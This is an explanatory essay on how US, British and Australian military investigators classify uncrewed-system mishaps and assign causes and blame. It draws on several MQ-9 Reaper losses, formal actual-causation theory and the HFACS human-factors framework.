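# How Investigations of Uncrewed Military System Mishaps Assign Causes and Responsibility

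## Uncrewed systems, mishaps and the investigations that follow

Uncrewed military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that armed forces operate with nobody aboard. When one of them crashes, sinks or hurts someone, the service that owns it usually opens an inquiry. Investigators find it harder to judge how much each factor contributed than they would for a crewed aircraft, because a pilot who may be a continent away, a radio link, an autopilot and the designers of all this equipment can each affect the same few seconds of flight. Armed forces investigate under rules they wrote mostly for crewed aviation. Before anyone examines the wreckage, those rules determine whether the loss counts as a mishap, which board investigates it, and how much of the findings outsiders can read.

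### Flying an aircraft from the ground

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed surveillance drone that the US Air Force has flown since 2007. Its basic crew is a pilot, who flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who points the cameras and the targeting laser. They sit side by side in a ground control station, a cabin or room full of screens, with a stick, throttle and pedals much like a cockpit's. Unlike a pilot in a cockpit, they can't hear the engine, feel vibration or the start of a stall, or look out of the side, so they know about the aircraft only what its sensors measure and its radio sends.

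Commands and video travel between the operator and the aircraft over either a line-of-sight link or a satellite link. A line-of-sight link runs directly between a ground antenna and the aircraft. It has little delay, but hills and the curve of the earth block it, which limits its range to about 200 kilometres. A satellite link reaches almost anywhere but adds delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command travels at least 72,000 kilometres to reach the aircraft. That takes about a quarter of a second, and the picture showing the result takes another quarter-second to return. Encoding and processing can push the total delay past a second, which is tolerable at 20,000 feet but makes the aircraft harder to control just above a runway.

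The Air Force usually splits an uncrewed flight between two crews. A launch crew at the airfield handles the takeoff and climb over a line-of-sight link. A mission crew, often in the United States while the aircraft is in the Middle East or Africa, then takes over by satellite and hands the aircraft back for landing. During a handover the crews talk to each other and work through a checklist, largely to make sure that the levers and switches in the receiving station match those in the station giving up control. If they don't, the aircraft takes the new settings the moment control passes. Newer equipment lets a Reaper take off and land automatically under the mission crew's supervision, which can remove the need for a handover.

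For most of a flight, the pilot enters a heading, height and speed, or a series of waypoints, and an autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow them. The pilot of an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, uses a keyboard and mouse instead of a stick.

"Remotely piloted" covers a wide range of arrangements. Remote control, in the strict sense, means a person commands each movement as it happens, as when a Reaper pilot lands by stick while watching the nose camera. Automation means the machine carries out a procedure people fixed in advance, such as flying from one waypoint to the next. With an autonomous function, the machine selects the action using its own decision rules, without a human command at that moment. For example, software on an uncrewed boat detects a fishing vessel ahead and works out a course around it.

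The line between automation and autonomy is not sharp. When the link fails, a drone normally follows a lost-link profile, a route or action that people programmed beforehand. The advance programming looks like automation, but the software detects the failure and starts the manoeuvre without a human command, which looks more like autonomy. Investigators therefore have no obvious answer to the question of who was flying at that moment.

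### What counts as a mishap, and how bad a one

In American military usage, a mishap is an unplanned event that causes damage, injury or death, excluding losses to an enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), the instruction that governs the service's public inquiries, also excludes damage from manoeuvring against a threat that the crew only perceived.

Mishap classes run from A, the most severe, to E, and either the cost of a mishap or the injuries it causes can determine its class. The Naval Safety Command gives these thresholds, in force since 1 October 2019, and Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) gives the same dollar figures.

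| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital as inpatients |
| C | $60,000 to under $600,000 | Non-fatal injury that costs working time beyond the day or shift |
| D | $25,000 to under $60,000 | Lesser recordable injury or illness |
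| E | Under $25,000 | Anything slighter |

The cost threshold for a Class A mishap was $500,000 until 1989 and then $1 million. At the services' request, the Department of Defense (2009) raised it to $2 million from October 2009. Because the threshold rose again between 2018 and 2020, a drone that needed $2.2 million of repairs was a Class A mishap in 2018 but a Class B mishap in 2020.

The Pentagon's department-wide mishap rules exempt smaller drones from the table's provision that any destroyed aircraft is a Class A mishap. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) counts drones as aircraft, so without the exemption, the loss of a hand-launched drone would rank with the loss of a bomber. The Pentagon sorts uncrewed aircraft into five groups by weight, operating height and speed. For the three smallest groups, up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), only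 the cost of the damage and any injuries determine the class. If a crash destroys a drone but hurts nobody, it is Class D for a $40,000 drone and Class B for a $700,000 one. The destruction of a Reaper, which costs tens of millions of dollars, is Class A under both the destroyed-aircraft test and the cost test.

Some losses are not reportable mishaps. A commander may decide that a mission is worth the probable loss of a drone and send it, for example, into icing that would normally keep it on the ground. If it then crashes, the Department of the Air Force asks only for an e-mail to its chief of safety with the date, the place, a short narrative and the name of whoever accepted the risk. This is sensible because the commander chose to fly knowing the drone might be lost. But if two identical drones ice up and crash in the same weather, the mishap record will include only the one whose commander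 had not formally accepted the risk.

### The Air Force's two inquiries

A serious Air Force mishap normally leads to two inquiries, conducted one after the other and kept separate. The Army and Navy make the same division, but what the Air Force calls an accident investigation is a "legal accident" investigation in the Army and a "JAGMAN" investigation in the Navy.

The safety investigation comes first, and its only purpose is to prevent future mishaps. The commander of the major command responsible for the aircraft appoints the board. Major commands are the Air Force's top-level divisions, such as Air Combat Command, and their commanders ordinarily cannot delegate the appointment for an on-duty Class A mishap. The board gathers within days and then has about thirty days to finish. According to Air Combat Command, the board spends the first week to ten days collecting facts at the site and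 interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks on findings and recommendations, which it then briefs to the commander.

The board's report has a factual part, which others may see, and a privileged part, which the Air Force withholds from the public even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of the Air Force treats the board's analysis, findings, causes, recommendations and deliberations as privileged, along with any simulation that reflects the board's reasoning. An animation that a technician makes purely from recorder data is not privileged. This matters for drones because they send so much data about their actions to the ground.

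Statements can also be privileged if the witness gave them under a promise of confidentiality. The board may offer this promise only to witnesses it judges reluctant to talk or to have an interest in keeping quiet, and it may make the same offer to the contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment. A witness who lies loses the protection for the whole statement. The promise is available in aviation mishaps but generally not in ground, motor vehicle or afloat ones, unless the chief of safety's office approves an exception, for example because the equipment is complex or specifically military. A Reaper pilot can therefore often talk in confidence, while a ground robot operator who made a comparable error usually cannot.

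Nobody may use privileged material to discipline a service member, write a reprimand, hold back a promotion or determine financial liability. A service member who misuses it commits an offence under military law. Commanders may not consult the safety report when deciding whether to open a legal inquiry. The Department of the Air Force justifies these restrictions on the grounds that causes must be found quickly and that confidentiality encourages candour.

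The accident investigation board inquires into the facts, writes a report for public release, and preserves evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action. A federal statute keeps the investigators' opinion on the cause out of court. The commander of a major command appoints the board, and is normally the same commander who appointed the safety board. The commander may delegate this task only to the deputy commander. In approving the report, the commander certifies that it meets the legal requirements, but need not agree with its opinion on the cause.

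The U.S. Air Force draws the board's members mostly from outside the unit that had the mishap, and the board's president must come from outside the wing, the larger formation that includes the unit. If anyone died, the president must be a general or an officer already selected for that rank. For a crewed aircraft, the president must ordinarily be a pilot, navigator or air battle manager who knows that type of aircraft or a similar one. For a drone, the president need not be a flyer if someone on the board has relevant experience with the system.

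The accident board cannot start until it has the factual part of the safety board's report. It is not allowed to see the privileged part, and a member who does see it is removed from the board, with a limited exception for the legal adviser and the recorder. Suppose a Reaper pilot skipped a checklist step during a handover. The pilot may admit this to the safety board under a promise of confidentiality and explain that the whole squadron skips it. The accident board gets the logs, which show a lever in the wrong place, but must conduct its own interview without promising confidentiality, perhaps after reading the pilot a suspect's rights. It may or may not learn about the squadron's habit. The public account of a mishap is therefore likely to be firmer on what the machine recorded than on why people acted as they did. Outsiders cannot tell where the two boards disagree, and they do not see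 the safety board's recommendations, so they may learn why a drone crashed but never learn what the Air Force decided to change.

An accident board is optional when a mishap damaged only government property and did not destroy the aircraft. Even when a drone was destroyed, the commander can choose not to convene a board if only federal property was damaged and no safety investigation has been or will be held. Before deciding, the commander must consider whether anyone is likely to file a claim and whether the press will take an interest.

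The commander may choose an abbreviated accident investigation when a board is optional, or when a board is required but the mishap caused no death or permanent serious injury, has attracted no unusual public interest, and is not expected to lead to claims, litigation or discipline. A drone crash in empty desert easily meets these conditions. An abbreviated board needs only a president and a legal adviser, who may do all their work remotely, and it may interview fewer witnesses and examine the engineering in less depth. The U.S. Air Force insists that the quality must not suffer, but two people working remotely will probably find organisational causes less often than a full board on site. The report's cover must carry the word "abbreviated", which helps readers comparing reports tell the two kinds apart.

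The rules differ for ground accidents, whether or not the vehicle is crewed. An Air Force ground accident board reports the facts but gives no opinion on the cause unless the Air Force's lawyers authorise one in advance. After a serious accident, the public may therefore get a complete chronology without a stated cause.

### Britain and Australia

Britain holds one main inquiry, while the US Air Force holds two. Service inquiries are held under the Armed Forces Act 2006 and regulations made in 2008. For safety matters, the Director General of the Defence Safety Authority, an independent regulator and investigator within the Ministry of Defence, decides whether to hold one. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1420*, that decision is final. No cost threshold triggers an inquiry. Under the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations*, accident investigators usually assess the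 event within 48 hours, and the Director General then considers the injuries, the damage, the lost capability, the lessons that could be learned and the likely press interest. If the Director General declines, one of the military commands can still hold its own inquiry.

The panel usually has a president of about lieutenant colonel's rank and two members, assisted by legal and human-factors specialists. It can take evidence on oath and seek orders that compel civilian witnesses to appear. The Defence Safety Authority describes its investigations as no-blame, and aims to circulate the finished report inside the forces about a year after the inquiry opens. A redacted version that includes the recommendations usually then goes on the government's website. If a death leads to an inquest, the coroner receives the unredacted report, whereas an American safety board's privileged findings could not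 go to a court in that way. Because the British system shows outsiders more of the investigators' reasoning, witnesses have less assurance about who will see their evidence.

Less serious events may get a non-statutory inquiry, which one investigator can conduct. Witnesses do not give evidence under oath and cannot be compelled to take part, and the report normally stays on the ministry's internal network.

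Australia's command-led safety investigations are the most explicitly non-punitive of these. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Aviation Safety Reporting and Investigation Guidebook* (2018) keeps them separate from discipline and forbids investigators to recommend disciplinary or administrative action. If an offence looks likely, investigators suspend work and tell the chain of command. Commanders judge behaviour separately, using their own tool. Australia has also had to fit small drones into a classification scale made for bigger aircraft. The Authority's *Classification of Aviation Event* requires staff recording the destruction of certain drones to switch off the software's automatic calculation and select Class B by hand.

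### Which reports reach the public

The US Air Force releases its accident board reports, which are the largest body of detailed public findings on military drone losses. Britain publishes fewer reports, though they tend to be long. By January 2017, the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013) collection held three on uncrewed aircraft. One covers the loss of a Hermes 450 in October 2011, and the other two cover crashes of Watchkeeper, the British Army drone derived from the Hermes 450, at West Wales Airport in 2014 and Boscombe Down in 2015. The US Army and Navy seldom post their legal investigations, and outsiders mostly get them through Freedom of Information Act requests. Australian investigators enter the results of command-led investigations in Sentinel, the forces' internal reporting software.

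Even within the United States, the military services record mishaps differently. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020), which drew on thousands of mishap reports, found that the services lacked standardised procedures and consistent processes for mishap reporting. Public documents therefore cover large, expensive Air Force aircraft best. A fault that mainly wrecks small Army drones could be common for years and barely appear in public records.

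## What investigators mean by a cause

A US Air Force accident report ends with a statement of opinion, in which the president of the board names the cause of the mishap and any substantially contributing factors. The cause is what the president judges brought about the mishap. A substantially contributing factor played an important part but ranks below the cause. The president may name more than one cause. *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (Air Combat Command, 2025) lists two causes for the crash of a Reaper at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023. One was the loss of the uplink.

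British service inquiry panels sort factors into four categories, based on what would have happened without them. A causal factor led directly to the accident, alone or with other factors, and without it the accident would not have happened. A contributory factor made the accident more likely, though it might have happened anyway. An aggravating factor made the result worse, as a full fuel tank does when a heavy landing starts a fire. An "other" factor played no part in this accident but could cause or worsen a later one.

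American opinions usually give the ranking without a test of this kind. They also have no separate category for a weakness that the board noticed but that did no harm in the mishap, so the president either calls it a contributing factor or mentions it only in the narrative.

### How sure a president has to be

The standard of proof today is a preponderance of the evidence, which means a finding must be more likely true than not. Earlier boards used "clear and convincing evidence", a standard that has no fixed percentage but that lawyers usually explain as "highly probable".

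The president still applied the stricter standard in the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Reaper that fell into the Indian Ocean on 4 April 2012, minutes after leaving the Seychelles. Presidents also applied it to losses of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, including one described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak Caused Predator Crash in Afghanistan*. By May 2015, when a board began investigating a Reaper lost the previous December, the standard was preponderance of the evidence. The Air Force therefore changed the standard sometime between the two Reaper inquiries.

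The 2015 board applied the lower standard without explaining why, so the reason has to be inferred. A strict standard mainly protects people from wrongful findings in court, and federal law already keeps these opinions out of court. A strict standard also leaves more losses unexplained, a particular problem with drones because their wreckage often lies on the seabed or in places where nobody will send a recovery team. Either consideration could have led the Air Force to lower the standard, and perhaps both did. A board president who named a cause in 2012 was claiming more certainty than one who names a cause now.

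### The washer in the console

On 10 April 2019 the Air Force lost an MQ-9A because of a fault on the ground. A loose washer inside the control console shorted some pins, and the console began to send commands that nobody had given. Some shut down the engine. Others were false stick commands, which were masked at first by the autopilot's hold modes, which keep the aircraft at its set heading, height or speed. The crew worked through the checklist, which required them to switch the hold modes off, and the false stick commands then took effect.

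The president of the accident board named the washer as the cause and cleared the crew. The president also listed two substantially contributing factors, the design of the console and the software's fault logic, meaning its rules for recognising and handling bad inputs.

A but-for test checks, for each condition, whether the mishap would have happened without it. The table shows this test for the engine shutdown, which came first.

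| Condition | Would the engine have stopped without it? | President's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A washer lying across the pins | No | Cause |
| A console design that let loose metal short the pins | No | Substantially contributing factor |
| Fault logic that let the false signals through as commands | Probably not | Substantially contributing factor |
| The crew switching off the hold modes | Yes, it had already stopped | Not a factor |
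| The crew neither muting the command link nor swapping consoles | Yes, though the aircraft might have survived | Not a factor |

The washer, the design and the fault logic all seem to have been necessary for the mishap. A British panel applying its own definitions could have called all three causal. So the but-for test does not explain why the president named only the washer as the cause, and the president must also have considered something else.

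The most natural cause to name is the out-of-place washer. It distinguished this flight from the uneventful ones, which used the same console design and software. The washer explains why this Reaper crashed on this day much better than it explains why a Reaper could crash in this way at all. Removing it repairs one console, but a better design would protect every console against any part that might come loose inside.

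Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Crash Caused by Faulty Engine Design* describes a Reaper whose compressor bearing failed. The board president, Kennedy, named the engine's design as the cause, and listed the brake system's design and a delay in collecting and analysing oil samples as contributing factors. Maintainers had taken a sample on 2 September 2018 that contained metal particles from the failing bearing, but it reached the laboratory too late and the aircraft flew. The facts also allowed Kennedy to call the bearing the cause and the design a contributing factor, which would have matched the washer report. Counts of causes across reports can therefore mislead, because "design" may not mean the same thing each time it appears, and a design may be flawed even when a report does not list it as the cause.

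### What a formal definition adds

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make judgements of this kind exact. Zibaei and Borth (2024), in *Building causal models for finding actual causes of unmanned aerial vehicle failures*, applied one such theory to small civilian drones that run ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. They distinguished type causality, whether events of one kind cause events of another, from actual causality, whether one particular event caused another. An accident board needs to establish actual causality, such as whether loose metal shorted a particular console, and the general knowledge that loose metal can short a console is not enough.

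Their opening example is a small graph, drawn from users' forum posts, with two routes to a crash. On one route, the drone flies fast and low, comes down very hard and crashes. On the other, a glitch in the barometer, which the drone uses to judge its height, leads directly to a crash. If a flight log contains the fast, low flight, the glitch and the crash, but no hard landing, the first route cannot explain the crash because its middle step never happened. Removing the glitch from the model while keeping everything else the same also removes the crash, so the glitch is the actual cause.

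The most widely used definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and Zibaei and Borth relied on it. In one standard version, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if they stay as they actually were and X is changed, the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of X would satisfy the second condition, so the cause contains nothing superfluous.

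When the set of fixed facts is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Fixing some facts helps when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a second loose washer would have shorted the same pins a moment later if the first had not. Write F for the first washer making contact, T for the second making contact and S for the engine shutdown. The second washer makes contact only if the first does not, so T = not F, and either contact stops the engine, so S = F or T. In fact F was true and T was false. If F had been false, T would have been true and the engine would still have stopped, so the plain but-for test wrongly implies that the first washer did not cause the shutdown. If T is held false, as it actually was, the engine keeps running without F, and the definition correctly identifies the first washer as a cause.

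The real case has no second washer. The shutdown is S = W and D and L, where W is the washer, D is the design and L is the fault logic. Changing any one of the three from true to false prevents the shutdown, so each is an actual cause, and the definition does not rank them. Ranking them as the president did requires a judgement about which conditions were normal. "Normal" can mean usual or proper. The washer was abnormal in both senses, which may be why it seems such an obvious choice. The design was usual but arguably not proper. It is similarly unclear whether software that correctly follows a bad specification counts as faulty.

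The formal definition is more useful when applied to the crew. Once the engine had stopped, the aircraft went out of control because false stick commands were arriving and the hold modes were off. Both conditions were necessary, and the crew had switched the modes off, so their action was an actual cause of the loss of control in the same sense that the washer was an actual cause of the shutdown. But they were following the checklist, and the hold modes had hidden the false commands that made switching them off dangerous. The president could therefore clear the crew without denying that their action made things worse.

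### Remedies that nobody had prescribed

In April 2019, the crew could have muted the command link to stop the false commands from reaching the aircraft, or swapped consoles, since the pilot's and the sensor operator's workstations can both fly a Reaper. No published procedure called for either step in that emergency, and the board president did not fault the crew for not taking them.

Neither idea is unusual, and a crew in 2019 might have thought of either. When a Reaper lost engine power over the Mediterranean in December 2024, the crew tried a "rack swap", in which the pilot and sensor operator exchange workstations. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) describes this as a last-ditch attempt, and it made no difference because the fault was in the aircraft. In August 2025 another crew lost contact close to the ground and then disabled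 the command link, as required.

However, the crew would first have had to suspect their own console while dealing with a stopped engine. Muting the link also means giving up control of the aircraft and leaving it to its lost-link profile, so a crew that guessed wrong could lose a drone they might have saved. For these reasons, the president's leniency looks reasonable even apart from the lack of a written procedure.

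Another board president was less lenient. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* covers the loss of a Reaper on 12 December 2014. The emergency began at about 16:30 GMT. The satellite link dropped for about a minute, and when it returned the pilot saw a warning that the aircraft was running on its batteries. The starter-generator, which supplies the aircraft's electricity, had failed. A Reaper uses electric motors to steer and to lower its landing gear, and the batteries last about an hour. Flying back to base against the wind would have taken about an hour. An emergency airfield, where a non-Air Force agency had a ground crew, was 35 minutes away with a tailwind.

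The crew directed the aircraft toward the emergency airfield and switched off whatever they could spare, but the voltage was still lower than they expected. At 16:47 they uploaded a route and permanently turned off the satellite link to save power. Nobody could then control the aircraft until the ground crew at the airfield made contact by line of sight.

That ground crew had a different version of the Reaper's flight software loaded. Changing versions normally takes five to ten minutes, and longer if the crew has to find the software and learn its checklists. The aircraft circled for about 20 minutes before they gained control. By then the voltage was too low to lower the landing gear without risking a complete loss of power, and a supervisor directed them to ditch the aircraft in the mountains. It hit the ground at about 17:37, about 11 minutes after they took over. It must therefore have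 reached the airfield at about 17:06, with roughly half an hour of battery left.

The president named the generator failure as the cause and found two substantially contributing factors. One was the delay in loading the software, which the president linked to the mission crew commander not mentioning the software version when telephoning ahead. The other was the pilot's decision not to lower the landing gear before turning off the satellite link. Written guidance did not specifically require either step. The squadron's guidance on what to pass to the other crew listed only "other pertinent information as required", and neither that guidance nor the generator checklist directed the pilot to lower the gear in this situation. The president also accepted that the pilot could not have foreseen the software delay.

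So one president counted a crew's failure to take two steps that the manuals did not prescribe as contributing factors, and another, four years later, did not count such omissions. The cases differ in that the 2014 crew had a plain warning about what had failed and knew that the power was running out. The president called lowering the gear early "a prudent decision", which suggests that the test was what a careful crew would have thought to do, whatever the manuals contained. The 2019 crew can still pass that test, because their problem was much harder to recognise. But prudence is a much vaguer standard than a checklist, and a president applies it knowing how the flight ended.

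In the 2014 findings, the president also wrote only that the ground crew "may have been able" to gain control with more voltage left and recover the aircraft if the commander had passed on the software version. The finding about the landing gear also used "may". A preponderance of the evidence therefore supported the claim that these omissions reduced the aircraft's chances, but it did not have to show that a different choice would have saved it. This is close to the British definition of a contributory factor and much weaker than a but-for cause.

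In the section on supervision, the board found no evidence that mission oversight was a factor, even though the commander providing that oversight had left out the software version.

### Whether blame follows causation

Less than a year later, a similar emergency led to a different ranking. Aerotech News reported that a Reaper's starter-generator failed about 80 minutes into a flight on 24 November 2015, and the crew asked a nearby alternate ground crew to take over. The alternate crew had not properly calibrated their station to fly the MQ-9A, and the aircraft went out of control. All three of its flight control assemblies failed, so neither crew could land it. The mission crew's pilot guided it into the ground in an unpopulated area. The president of the U.S. Air Force board named the alternate crew's failure to calibrate the station properly as the cause.

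Neither crew would have needed help from another station if its generator had not failed. Investigators treated that failure as the cause in 2014, but as background to the ground crew's error in 2015. One reason for the difference is physical. In 2014 the people on the ground failed to rescue an aircraft that was running out of power, whereas in 2015 they took over an aircraft that could still fly and made it uncontrollable. The other reason is that the 2015 ground crew broke the rules by not calibrating its station for the aircraft before taking control.

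Comparing the November 2015 mishap with the April 2019 washer mishap helps separate those two reasons. In both, the crew's action made a controllable aircraft uncontrollable. The 2015 crew used a badly calibrated station, and the 2019 crew switched off the hold modes. Investigators named the 2015 crew's error, a departure from what their job required, as the cause of the mishap. The 2019 crew had done what their job required, and investigators did not count their action even as a contributing factor.

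This suggests that boards use causation to list candidates and then use expected conduct to rank the people on the list. Three mishaps with different facts cannot prove a general rule, and the 2019 crew also had the excuse that a broken console had given them false information. Still, the pattern is easy to defend as a way of deciding whom to criticise, since it would be unfair to blame people for following their instructions. It is less suitable for deciding what to repair, because a checklist step that can make a fault worse needs attention whether or not the crew who followed it deserve criticism.

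The same habit may explain two findings in the bearing case that seem to conflict. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kennedy found that a delay in collecting and analysing oil samples had contributed to the crash, but that maintenance and human error had not. People collect, ship and test oil samples, so the delay was human in the ordinary sense. Presumably Kennedy saw nobody who had broken a rule, and so did not count the delay as an error.

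### Naming a cause without the wreckage

Nobody recovered the Reaper that crashed in December 2014. General Atomics, which makes the aircraft, studied the data logs from the two ground stations and concluded that the generator had failed after several minutes of erratic voltage, much as other Reaper generators had. Without the hardware it could not determine why. The U.S. Air Force board therefore could not explain the generator failure, which was the cause, although it could explain two contributing factors in detail.

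That imbalance is not surprising, because the generator did not survive the crash but the evidence for the contributing factors did. Those factors concerned what people had done on the ground, and the evidence came from witnesses, guidance documents and recorded times. A board without the hardware can still question the crew, so missing wreckage may lead an inquiry to focus more on human conduct, though later losses show that this does not always happen.

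A Reaper crashed 44 seconds after takeoff on 29 November 2023. The U.S. Air Force board that investigated the crash had no parts to examine, but it traced the loss of power to the fuel control unit, which meters fuel to the engine. The board president gave the cause as an "undetermined mechanical failure" and narrowed it to two possibilities.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) on the Mediterranean loss of 16 December 2024 is more specific and unusually clear about the limits of its evidence. Engine torque fell to zero within a second. Two instruments then gave different but accurate engine speeds, which is possible only if the propeller has decoupled from the engine. That finding would probably have met the old standard of proof as well as the new one. The board president also argued explicitly that, but for the decoupling, there would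 have been no sudden loss of torque and the crew would not have had to put the aircraft into the sea.

The president attributed the decoupling to a failure in the splined coupling assembly, a set of toothed parts that carries the engine's power to the gearbox. General Atomics thought a retaining ring inside the assembly was the part most likely to have failed. These rings had worn out early so often that Honeywell, the engine's maker, had begun to replace them every 3,000 hours as well as at the 6,000-hour overhaul. This engine was only about halfway to its next ring replacement. The president declined to name the ring as the cause, because without the wreckage a definitive cause could not meet the preponderance standard. An explanation can be the most likely one without being more likely than not, as when it has a 40 per cent chance and six others have 10 per cent each.

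Air Combat Command added that there was not enough evidence to support any contributing factor. That leaves open whether there were any.

The president of the next board went further on evidence that was not obviously stronger. In August 2026 Air Combat Command released the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper lost in the Middle East on 31 August 2025. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, described the crash as previously unreported. The aircraft was on its first flight after an engine change and had flown normally for 18 hours and 40 minutes when its fuel flow spiked and the engine lost all torque. Two automatic restarts failed, as did two manual attempts, the second of which the checklist did not require. The crew brought the aircraft down in open desert, where its landing gear collapsed.

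The president found that the cause was a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit. General Atomics reproduced the spike in fuel flow in its laboratory by suddenly closing the engine's fuel shutoff valve, so the valve had probably closed without a command. Stray voltage could have closed it. Honeywell had once seen a wire short and spark while testing one of these units, and General Atomics knew of units in which a sensor wire had chafed. A chafed wire would also explain why a speed sensor in the same unit failed at the same time.

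This is a good explanation because one damaged wire accounts for two faults. But the board wrote in the factual part of the report that the wire "likely" failed through chafing, and the president dropped the "likely" in the opinion. The standard of proof permits that, because a cause only has to be more probable than not. But a chain of probable steps can fall below that threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the valve was 90 per cent likely to have closed by itself, that if it did, a short in the unit was 80 per cent likely to be the reason, and that if so, chafing was 70 per cent likely to have caused the short. The probability of the whole chain is then just over 50 per cent. With slightly less confidence at any step, the president would have had to stop at "a failure in the fuel control unit", as the 2023 board did.

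The president named no contributing factors, although the report describes several possible ones. Most aircraft types need a check flight after an engine change, but the Reaper does not, and nobody flew one. Nobody had told the crew about the new engine. These points matter little under a but-for test. The engine ran well for almost 19 hours, so a short check flight would probably have found nothing, and knowing about the change would not have helped the crew restart it.

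The engine inspection is a stronger candidate. Honeywell inspected the engine in April 2025, but its standard inspection does not include removing the top cover of the fuel control unit. If the wire was already damaged, as the board thought likely, someone who removed the cover might have seen the damage. A British panel could have recorded the inspection as a contributory factor and the missing check flight as an "other" factor. The American board found that everyone had followed the applicable maintenance guidance, and treated maintenance procedures as no factor in the mishap.

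The board did list three human factors as "relevant" under HFACS, the Pentagon's classification system for human causes: an automated system that created a hazard, inadequate planning or briefing, and unclear or inadequate guidance. It did not connect any of them to a particular event, and none appears in the president's opinion.

In all three losses after 2014, the board relied on data from the aircraft because it had no engine to take apart. General Atomics did the analysis in the Mediterranean and Middle East cases. The company knows the aircraft better than anyone, but it has an interest in whether a board blames a part, a design or a crew. Boards also cannot always get the company's help. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the inquiry in the bearing case was delayed because staff at General Atomics and the Air Force's acquisition centre had already worked with the safety board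 and seen its privileged material.

In the August 2025 case, the aircraft came down near the spot the crew had chosen, and people reached it afterwards. They removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest on site, including the fuel control unit that could have settled whether the wire had chafed.

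## Operator error and interface design

The boards that examined the Reaper losses of December 2024 and August 2025 traced them to broken parts. In many other losses, the board president has cited something the crew did or failed to do. An operator error is an act or omission by the people controlling a vehicle that contributes to a mishap and departs from what they intended or from what the situation or the rules required. The term excludes errors by mechanics and designers, although these can put the operator in a position where a mishap is likely.

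### Slips, mistakes and violations

A slip happens when someone has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the wrong key or forgetting a step. A mistake happens when someone does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong for the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule by someone who did not want the mishap that followed.

A Reaper crash in Africa on 11 February 2024 began with what looks like a slip. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, the pilot started an automatic takeoff, and the software set the engine to full power while the throttle lever stayed at idle. The pilot skipped the checklist step of pushing the lever to 100 per cent, which was needed because the engine follows the lever once the automatic system is off. Twenty-one seconds after takeoff, the pilot switched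 to manual control and thrust fell towards idle. The pilot began raising the throttle 22 seconds later but commanded full power only one second before the aircraft hit the ground, with the engine still near idle.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash* describes a pilot who, while taking over a Reaper, saw it climbing to a preprogrammed height and thought it was malfunctioning. To disengage the autopilot, the pilot switched the aircraft to its landing configuration, which also disables the stall protection. The aircraft stalled while the pilot was busy with the handover checklist. When the sensor operator pointed out the stall, the pilot added power and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. The pilot was experienced, with 767 hours on the Reaper and 451 hours of instructing on it.

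The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), the current American classification, calls violations "known deviations". It divides them into three kinds: a work-around that the person thought best at the time, a shortcut that the whole unit tolerates (such as a squadron's habit of skipping a slow step in the handover checklist), and indiscipline.

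Violations seem to be the rarest type of operator error. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review of American military drone accidents written for the Federal Aviation Administration, describes an Army study of 18 drone accidents involving human error. In that study, six accidents involved decision errors, four involved skill-based errors, three involved errors of perception and two involved violations.

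A lever in the wrong position looks the same in recorded data whether the pilot forgot it, misunderstood it or ignored the rule about it, but the remedies differ. Telling people to be careful does little to prevent slips, because careful people make them too. A control that is hard to leave in the wrong position does more. Training and clearer information help prevent mistakes. After a violation, the investigator has to find out why people thought the rule was worth breaking.

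### The four levels of HFACS

HFACS builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of an organisation's defences has holes and a mishap occurs when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, the last acts before the mishap, from latent failures, which already existed. The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Version 7.0* directs investigators to start with the acts and work back through preconditions, supervision and organisational influences.

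The February 2024 crash includes an example at each level. The table lists these examples beside the president's ranking, as reproduced in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*.

| Level | What it covers | Example from the crash | President's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | What the operator did or failed to do | The pilot left the lever at idle, then raised it too late | Two causes |
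| Preconditions | The state of the operator, the crew and their surroundings, including equipment | The crew coordinated poorly before takeoff | Substantially contributing factor |
| Supervision | What leaders in the unit did, allowed or failed to correct | The squadron's crews habitually switched to manual control at low height | Substantially contributing factor, for the low height |
| Organisational influences | Policy, training programmes, resources and culture | Airspace requirements at the home base led to the habit | Not ranked |

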